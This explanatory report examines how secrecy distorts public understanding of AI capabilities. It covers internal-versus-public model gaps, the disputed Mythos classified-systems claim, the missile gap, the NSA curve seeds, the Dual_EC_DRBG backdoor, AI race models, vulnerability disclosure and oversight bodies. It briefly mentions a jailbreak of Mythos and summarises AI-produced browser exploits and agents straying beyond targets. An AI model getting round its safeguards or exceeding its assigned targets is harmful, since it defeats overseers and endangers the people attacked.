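The first four figures come from *How useful is the information you get*, Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck asked how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much as an employee of a frontier company knows today, and guessed 2.5 months. That figure covers knowledge of safety methods and office politics as well as models. It is for a well-connected outsider who talks to company staff all the time, so an ordinary reader of the news is probably further behind.

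The last figure is closer to a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company and included a chart of its internal and public models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the two sets of models day by day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable model.

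Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its own index, or 2 points a month. At that rate, 5 points would be roughly two and a half months. This agrees with Buck's guess, but that may be a coincidence, because a point may not mean the same thing on both indices.

METR's chart could also understate the gap. It dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the chart would miss the weeks when only a small team had access. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors.

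Later reports suggest a wider gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, some of whom said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources were anonymous, and some were arguing with their executives about safety. But outsiders can check part of the claim, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Such a proof is good evidence of what a model can do at its best, but not of how it performs on everyday work such as breaking into a network.

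Whether the gap keeps growing depends on competition. Buck thought rivalry would push companies to release models sooner, unless one got so far ahead that it no longer felt the pressure. An internal model can help a company gain such a lead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. He wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

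In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Twenty people are too few for a forecast, but their reasons are plausible. One said companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. If progress speeds up, internal models will get further ahead of public ones even if the delay before release stays at two or three months.

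### Where a state could still be ahead

A government that gets early access to a model, by testing it before release or joining a restricted programme, shares the company's lead over the public. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, companies offered several models, including Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. This access can matter a great deal against another state. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lag by six to seven months in hacking, longer than their average lag. But early access can't put a government ahead of the company that built the model, and in the 2026 cryptography episode the companies warned the NSA.

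Intelligence agencies hold intercepted messages, radar recordings and records of past break-ins that no company can lawfully collect. A model trained on them could beat every commercial model at recognising a particular submarine or imitating a particular official. This lead could last for years, because competitors can't close it with more chips. It would be limited to narrow tasks like these, and outsiders have no public test that would reveal it.

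Epoch AI's researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, so an attacker can read it and try to exploit the flaw before users install the update. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Any intelligence agency could afford that many times over without a new building or a large contract.

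Low cost makes such a tool easy to hide, but it doesn't create a lead, because criminals and rival states can also afford it. An agency would be ahead only if it added something they lacked, such as flaws nobody else had found, access to the target's network or a better method of attack. Differential cryptanalysis was such a method, and the advantage it gave lasted 16 years. A similar secret might not last as long now that commercial models search for the same weaknesses. An agency could still be years ahead in one method of attack, though, while buying its general-purpose models from companies.

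## How does secrecy distort what people believe about AI capabilities and threats?

People who can't measure a secret programme tend to overestimate it when a striking claim gets out without its context, and to underestimate it when nothing gets out.

### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, as Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

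Rudd had told Warner this in a private briefing, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Warner repeated it while arguing that the government should require tests of frontier models before release. None of the witnesses was in a good position to correct him. The notice for the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four, from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute.

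The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June. About a week later the line spread on social media, where users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. On 22 June, TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* both narrowed "our classified systems" to the NSA's. TechSpot noted that no agency had confirmed the claim, but said that, if true, it meant a model had "autonomously" compromised those systems. Warner had not said that Mythos worked alone. Tom's Hardware gave the date of the hearing as the date of the test.

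Both sites also used the quotation to explain the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The government did not specify its concern in its letter to Anthropic, and the company said officials had told it only verbally about a possible narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Without a public explanation for the decision, many people connected it to the dramatic quotation from the day before. No public evidence shows that the test caused the ban.

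Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. Two days later, an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

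The correction also changed as people repeated it. Joshi had written that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". The word "surely" suggests an informed guess, but Tom's Hardware reported as fact that testers had paired Mythos with other tools in a simulated setting. On 25 June, after the official had spoken, a newspaper's version of Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) still carried the original claim under the words "NSA chief says". Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the first version.

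The corrected story leaves a lot unknown:

- **Rudd's words.** A US official told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, though Rudd did speak of hours rather than weeks. The NSA declined to comment, so the public doesn't know exactly what Rudd said.
- **The systems.** "Almost all" could refer to every classified network in the government or to the few that the testers tried.
- **Exploitation.** The official separated finding flaws from exploiting them, but did not say that Mythos never exploited any.
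- **Help from people.** Testers may have given the model source code, passwords or a connection inside the network, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain.
- **A comparison.** Nobody has published how long a human team or another model would have needed.

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists said in a letter to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions, so they had a reason to play down the danger.

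Warner gave his name but was repeating someone else's account. The official who spoke to the Associated Press may have known more, but Constantin points out that the AP's account comes from this one unnamed person, who may also have been Joshi's source. It is reasonable to believe that the test took place and that Mythos quickly found flaws, but any stronger claim depends on details that nobody has released.

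In November, the NSA's internal classified network suffered outages that lasted for days. The official explanation was routine, but outsiders could not rule out that AI was involved. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the outages to work on PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cited a source who confirmed that explanation but said it was unknown whether a person or an AI had found the underlying vulnerability.

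### The missile gap

American fears about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s are a better example of overestimation, because the true number is now known. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

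US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. The first three figures in the table come from their joint estimate of August 1960, and the fourth from the revised estimate of September 1961.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
| Revised joint estimate | 10 to 25 |
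| Actual number, by the usual later count | 4 |

The Air Force's forecast was 50 times too high, and even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times too high. The analysts had little direct evidence of missiles at launch sites, so they relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. But Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first ICBM, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better one.

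American secrecy prolonged the error. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union showed no sign of a large force. But the flights had not covered the whole country, and Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without revealing the flights. Satellite images later settled the question, and in October 1961 a Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was ahead.

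Anyone who estimates a state's secret AI from its chips or factories can overestimate it, because a state that could train a hundred hacking models may have trained only two. Such an error would be harder to correct for AI than for missiles, since satellites can photograph missile launchers but not models. Overestimates can also feed an arms race. Kennedy enlarged the American missile force even after the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union had disappeared.

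### The elliptic-curve seeds

Secrecy can also make people suspect something that never happened. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, each defined by an equation with fixed constants. For many of the curves, designers produced one constant by running an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the constant comes from the seed.

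This procedure stops a designer from choosing a convenient constant directly. But a designer who knows of a secret weakness in some curves can still try seeds until one produces a weak curve. The origin of the seeds therefore matters, and the NSA had supplied them without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

The best available explanation for the ECDSA curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could remember the exact words. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model tried the idea that the seeds came from a random number generator common in the 1990s. It found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026).

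The NSA's program used the time on the computer's clock to start the generator, then tried each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until it found a suitable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, described a separate version of the program that he wrote to check the result. For the P-256 curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate was the published seed.

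This leaves too little room for a planted weakness. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had about a billion choices:

2 × 365 × 86,400 × 16 ≈ 1.0 billion ≈ 2³⁰

The technique that two cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. The program produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is large enough to cover this. Even if a seed was chosen innocently, its curve could still have a weakness that nobody planted.

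Most specialists already trusted the curves, but Valsorda writes that the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, which is partly why he offered a reward for the answer. The secrecy also hurt the NSA. By the time it might have wanted to clear its name, Solinas had died and the accepted story was wrong.

### When the public knew too little

People had good reason to distrust the NSA. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the agency put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can often read messages encrypted with those keys.

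The generator uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s, that changes each round. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is impractical. In each round the generator releases most of the point sQ as its random output and uses sP to make the next secret number. Whoever chose P and Q could have arranged for P to equal dQ, and kept the number d. That person could reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

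d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Anyone who knew a secret number linking two constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, could use a sample of its output to predict everything it produced afterward. NIST approved the generator in 2006. A year later, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that someone might hold such a number, but they couldn't show that anyone did. In 2013, newspapers reported evidence of the NSA's role, based on files leaked by Edward Snowden, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the following year. For about seven years, an official standard had contained a weakness that its users knew of only as a theoretical possibility.

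In both cases the NSA supplied random-looking numbers without explaining them. Only the generator deserved distrust, so anyone who judged both cases by whether they trusted the agency would have been wrong about one of them.

People may underestimate AI partly because of how they test it. Most outside testers can use only released models, but an unreleased model produced the July attacks on HAWK and AES, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Tests of a released version can also mislead, as with Astra. According to TechSpot, Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but sends dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model.

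Outsiders can also misjudge which countries are most active. Researchers could study more than 9,000 Chinese military requests because China published them. Britain acknowledges its National Cyber Force but does not disclose how much the force uses AI. A count of public documents would therefore make China look far busier even if the two did the same amount of work per soldier. The Chinese requests are no longer online, so a researcher who started today might wrongly conclude that the PLA had lost interest.

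### Who gains from which story

Officials who want money or new powers can benefit from a frightening story. The Air Force, which gave the highest forecast of Soviet missiles, also wanted more missiles and bombers. Warner wanted a testing law. Other officials benefit from a reassuring story, including any who have to defend the security of the networks that Mythos supposedly broke into.

A company's interests can change within weeks. In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos was too good at hacking for a public release. The warning was also good advertising. In June, with its models under export controls, Anthropic said the behaviour that worried the government had revealed only a few minor, known bugs, and that rival models did the same. Both statements may be true, because the first was about the model's full abilities and the second about a single jailbreak, but each suited the company at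 the time. Tom's Hardware found that many commenters on a Claude Reddit forum suspected the NSA story itself was a marketing stunt.

Campaigners face similar temptations. Those who want strict rules or a pause benefit from the claim that AI can break into almost any secret network, while those who want wide access to AI have reason to call it hype. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the debate has had "an edge of panic" since April, and opposes ever-tighter restrictions on access.

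A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, and motives matter less in open research because rivals can repeat the work. When the evidence is secret, the people who could correct a claim often risk prosecution if they speak. Officials can also declassify the facts that help them and withhold the rest. The NSA could not have settled the argument about Mythos by publishing the test results, because the results would have shown attackers where to find the flaws.

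Repetition makes such a claim look better supported than it is. The stories in The Economist, TechSpot and Tom's Hardware all depended on one sentence from Warner about one conversation. Several reports count as strong evidence only if each could have been wrong independently of the others.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

Governments have their own reasons for disclosing or hiding their capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, studies "clandestine capabilities", military assets that work only if they stay secret. A state that reveals one may impress a rival and gain political influence, but the rival may then find a countermeasure. Hiding it preserves its value for war but means it can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces the problem with *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter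 an attack but has not yet told anyone about it.

Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have reason to reveal secret capabilities, though earlier scholars mostly thought they had little reason to. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it, and so don't depend on a single secret, or if they doubt that the rival can respond effectively.

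This reasoning suggests how states might treat different kinds of offensive AI:

| Capability | What a rival could do if it knew | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit for one unknown flaw | Fix the flaw, perhaps within days | Conceal |
| A model trained to recognise one type of radar | Change the radar's signals | Conceal |
| A large stock of attack drones | Build defences, slowly and at great cost | Reveal |
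| General skill at hacking, with no methods named | Take general precautions | Reveal |

If so, the public will hear a lot about drones and general skill and very little about particular exploits, regardless of which matters more in a war.

The theory fits Warner's remark badly, because a government would not normally tell its rivals that its classified networks were full of vulnerabilities. Warner was trying to persuade other Americans, and the theory leaves out such disputes because it treats the state as a single actor. According to War on the Rocks, some disclosure decisions also result from bureaucratic habit, such as following standard classification guidelines. Software spreads more easily than submarines, so a state that reveals an AI capability may help rivals copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated this general risk of diffusion in *Correspondence*.

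A state may also reveal something to provoke a reaction. War on the Rocks gives the example of American spending on bombers during the Cold War, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. A rival that builds expensive defences has less money for other weapons.

Some disclosures are meant to deceive. One case study in Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* is the Homing Overlay Experiments, American tests of a missile interceptor in 1983 and 1984. Congress's auditors found in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to set off an explosion on the target if the interceptor passed close by, so that Soviet sensors would record a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work in the first two tests, and officials dropped the plan before the fourth, which succeeded. An army could stage a demonstration of an AI weapon in a similar way, and this could mislead its own public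 as well as its rivals.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

Readers can't inspect secret evidence, but they can ask what a claim depends on.

- Who saw the evidence directly? Warner had heard about the test from Rudd, and Rudd may have heard about it from the testers.
- What exactly did the system do? "Found a flaw", "wrote an exploit" and "broke in" describe three different achievements, and headlines often swap them.
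- Was it a test, and what help did the system get? A model that starts inside a network has skipped a large part of an attacker's work.
- How well would a skilled person or an older model have done? "In hours" is impressive only if the usual time is much longer.
- Did someone count the weapons or estimate what a factory could make? The forecasts of the missile gap relied mostly on estimates.
- Do the reports have separate origins? Ten articles that quote the same official should count as roughly one.
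- What did the speaker want that week? A law, a budget, a sale or the end of a ban can affect which true facts a person chooses to mention.
- If the claim were false, how would anyone find out? If nobody could, the lack of a denial is no reason to believe it.
- Has anyone published something that outsiders can run for themselves? Valsorda's program is short, and it lets anyone check where the NSA's seeds came from without trusting the NSA, Anthropic or Valsorda.

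## Would more openness help, and who can check what stays secret?

Openness can correct some of the errors that secrecy causes, as when Valsorda ended years of speculation about the NSA's seeds by publishing a short program. But research on technology races suggests that rivals may take more risks when they know more about each other. Governments will also keep some offensive AI work secret in any case, so somebody has to check that work without publishing it.

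### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, which represents its skill and resources and is a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

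The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three levels of information. Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3.

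- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** Each team thinks it has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would gain it no more than it risks. Both choose complete safety. A wins and there is no risk of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice is a safety level of half one's capability, so A picks 0.75 and B picks 0.65. A wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
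- **Both teams know both capabilities.** If A chose 0.75 again, B could win by choosing just under 0.55, and B would prefer that to certain defeat. A has to cut its safety until B can't gain by overtaking it, which happens at 0.2. A wins, with an 80% risk of disaster.

Knowledge lowers the risk if the teams are far apart in capability. If B's capability were 0.4, A could choose complete safety and still win. In the private case A wouldn't know this, and the risk would stay at 25%.

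The paper's formulas average these outcomes over every possible pair of teams:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't a realistic policy because companies already know how good their own models are. The practical choice is between the last two columns. In this table, public knowledge is usually more dangerous between bitter rivals, and never safer. It can be safer when enmity is lower and capability matters less.

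A larger µ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. The risk then falls quickly in the private case, because strong teams can be careful and still compete, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. It falls more slowly in the public case, because two strong teams can still be close in skill.

The result relies on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Close rivals can therefore gain a lot from a tiny cut in safety.

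### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that rule. They kept the choice between safety and speed but let luck affect a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is "decisiveness", or how reliably a lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* = 1, 73% if *m* = 5 and 98% if *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

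When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely raises a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals are careful. In the paper's main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and those that learn they are close have less reason to take risks.

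Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end of a race or when states are improving a familiar technology. Frontier AI seems to be moving towards the second case, since developers have a fair idea of what they will gain from more compute. If Chinese models really are only about 90 days behind American ones, the rivals are also close. In the race models, the case against publicising capabilities is strongest when decisiveness is high and rivals are close.

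The warning applies much less to a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE. If one state builds a good hacking agent first, its rivals can build their own a month later, so it gains no permanent advantage.

Both papers also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone. But an agent that took down a foreign water utility would mostly hurt the utility's customers, so the agent's owner might take more risks than either model predicts. In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run risky tests too, each state benefited less from its own caution, and the risk rose.

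The information in these models is also limited to how capable each side is, and does not include how to make AI safer or what a system is for. An army could explain how it stops agents from straying beyond their targets without telling a rival how close the race was. The results are therefore a poor argument for hiding safety methods, accidents or total budgets.

History offers some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case of private information, which helped to drive the American force from 40 long-range missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. However, the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it. The missile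 build-up was also mainly a race to have more missiles, whereas the model is about racing to use a new technology before it is safe.

### Dangerous knowledge, and what secrecy costs

A separate argument for secrecy is that publishing a working exploit gives it to criminals as well as defenders. That is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking cryptography, and it is a good reason to hide the details of an attack.

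One reply is that rivals also race when they fear the worst. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a theoretical version of this argument for AI that could match people at most tasks. In its model, fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting, so the players race however large the shared catastrophe might be. If so, secrecy won't slow them down. But this result depends on the winner gaining a big advantage, which many offensive tools don't offer.

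Rivals could also share selectively. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader. The leader would still need to check that its rival had kept the agreement, which is feasible for a giant data centre but hard for a project with a hundred chips.

The other reply is that unfixed flaws endanger everyone who uses the same software, including the state that keeps them secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for Windows stolen from the NSA. A month later, a worm called WannaCry used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

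### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

American officials weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can submit the flaw for review. Officials from agencies that attack networks and agencies that protect them then discuss whether to tell the maker about the flaw or keep it secret for use in spying and attacks. If they keep it secret, they can reconsider later.

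The White House published the rules in November 2017. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), one advocate of reform welcomed the publication but objected that the rules were "policy not law", so any administration could change them "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required yearly reports on the process, but the executive branch still makes the decisions.

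The first public figures came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had apparently held on to at least ten flaws before deciding to disclose them.

The figure of 39 disclosed flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many officials kept secret. It would be most of the flaws if they reviewed 45, but only about a tenth if they reviewed 400. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the intelligence committees receive a classified report that gives the number of flaws submitted and also includes flaws that loopholes in the process excluded from review. The law, as posted on congress.wiki,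 requires the public appendix to give only the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. For 2023, ODNI reported the number patched as unknown.

AI could overwhelm this arrangement, because officials can debate a few dozen flaws one at a time but not the thousands that a model might find. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret as AI finds many more of them.

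AI also makes a flaw less likely to stay secret. If an agency keeps 100 flaws secret and a rival has a 5% chance of finding each one within a year, the rival will find about five. If a better model raises the chance to 40%, the rival will find about 40 and can use them against the agency's own country. The agency would also lose less by disclosing a flaw, because its model could soon find another.

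Publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers when nobody will write a fix. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) presents the case for a coordinated national and international effort, partly because the makers of many old systems no longer support them. The owners of such a system may have to replace it, and it remains vulnerable until they do.

The US government has a newer programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to flaws that AI finds. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

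In the 2026 cryptography episode, companies found the weaknesses and then told the government. OpenAI wrote in its copy of the joint statement that they had stressed "the need to move responsibly and quickly". It is unclear whether officials used the disclosure process. But the NSA could not have kept these weaknesses secret the way it could keep a flaw that only its own staff knew about.

### Who checks on the public's behalf

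Most people can't inspect classified work, so they depend on others who can. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, calls these others the public's surrogates. The familiar ones are congressional committees, courts, and whistleblowers or leakers. Deeks argues that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies could provide further checks, because they have expertise and sometimes control systems the government needs.

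AI makes oversight harder because secrecy surrounds software that even its programmers often can't explain, a problem Deeks calls the "double black box". A senator with the right clearance might learn that an AI system had recommended an airstrike, and then find that the officer who approved the strike couldn't explain the recommendation.

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks adds agency lawyers and inspectors general to the list of traditional checks. The seven main groups have very different powers:

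| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Secret briefings, budgets and reports that the law requires | Funding, and any activity that Congress bans |
| Courts | Evidence in a lawsuit or a request for surveillance | Surveillance or conduct that a judge finds unlawful |
| Agency lawyers | Plans, often before an operation | An operation, if officials follow their advice |
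| Inspectors general | Their agency's files and staff | Nothing directly, but they can investigate and report |
| Whistleblowers | The part of a project they work on | Nothing directly, but they can alert others |
| Companies | Their own models and contracts | Sales and technical support |
| Allies | Tools and intelligence that the two countries share | Their own data and cooperation |

Congress has the strongest formal powers. It controls spending, so it could refuse the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for DAWG. But legislators need to know what to ask about. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that they may not know how much autonomy a failed weapon had or whether officials used AI to write an intelligence report. They may also have little desire to find out, because both parties see AI as vital to competition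 with China.

Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk AI, like those it receives about covert action. Patel supports more reporting but notes that this approach is harder to apply to AI. A covert action is a discrete event, so officials can notify Congress of it. AI that helps run a battlefield may operate around the clock and influence thousands of decisions, and Congress would have to decide which ones merit a report.

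Lack of expertise also limits oversight. A US official said Senator Warner misunderstood the NSA director's private briefing about Mythos. Deeks cites a National Security Commission on AI report, which found that many government officials admitted they didn't understand basic AI concepts. Her proposal for a permanent joint committee with its own technical staff would address that weakness better than more briefings for the same people.

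Courts usually act only when someone brings them a case. Deeks described both Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, the university reported. People harmed by a secret system may never learn of it, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. WhatsApp's 2025 court victory over NSO Group was an exception, but NSO is a company, not a government.

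One American court does review secret surveillance regularly. For the largest programme, known as Section 702, it reviews the general rules but doesn't approve individual targets, who numbered nearly 300,000 in 2024. Deeks expects the court to ask what data an AI system learned from and how often it makes mistakes. Patel doubts that it will unless Congress tells it to. The court also depends on officials to describe their tools correctly. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from Deeks's book, intelligence officials once misunderstood NSA surveillance tools that didn't use AI and misinformed the court about them.

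Agency lawyers can object before an operation begins, earlier than a judge can. Deeks writes that they will struggle to find out what data a contractor used to train its software, and so whether the government obtained that data legally. Some laws assume that a person will make a judgement, and lawyers will have to decide whether software may make it instead. This gives engineers more influence, because they choose which outcomes a system should favour and may build a legal judgement into it without noticing.

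The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made these lawyers more important. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department insists that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". If suppliers can't set their own limits, the main question left is what counts as lawful, and the department's own lawyers will usually answer it first.

Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing inside their agencies. They can question staff and read files that journalists cannot see, though a faulty model may leave few records that explain its errors. Their independence is fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. Patel reports wider cuts to oversight staff and wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels, including for people who test AI for bias. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply reduced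 its central work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. Inspectors general will therefore have fewer test results to examine when they investigate whether a targeting system works.

Some agencies have given the same person two conflicting jobs. Patel notes that chief AI officers have to promote the use of AI and also make sure it is safe and respects people's rights. Splitting the jobs could make the safety work more independent, but might also leave the people who do it with less influence.

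Whistleblowers can take a complaint about classified work to an inspector general or, under certain rules, to the intelligence committees, but they risk prison if they go to the press. Deeks thinks AI weakens leaks as a check. One likely reason is that a memo ordering an illegal strike can make sense to any reader, but a file of model weights won't. Another is that if agents replace most of the people on a project, fewer people are left who might object. Leaks still mattered in 2026, when insiders told journalists about the pauses in cryptography research and about the companies' unreleased models.

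Deeks sees companies as a useful check because they know their own models better than any official does, while Patel thinks they are unlikely to restrain agencies whose business they want. The events of 2026 support both views. Toh and Ayoub write that the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, and that this led to the standoff over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then turned to other companies' models, so one company's refusal can reveal a disagreement without stopping the activity. A refusal would have more effect if every capable supplier joined it.

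Allies can ask questions as a condition of working together. In December 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency said the United States had briefed it on the cryptographic weaknesses, and it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. This gave the public a second official judgement without revealing the method. That judgement is weaker than a fully independent test because the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together and may share an interest in keeping the same things secret.

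### Assessors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw an AI company's models shortly before release, if at all. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

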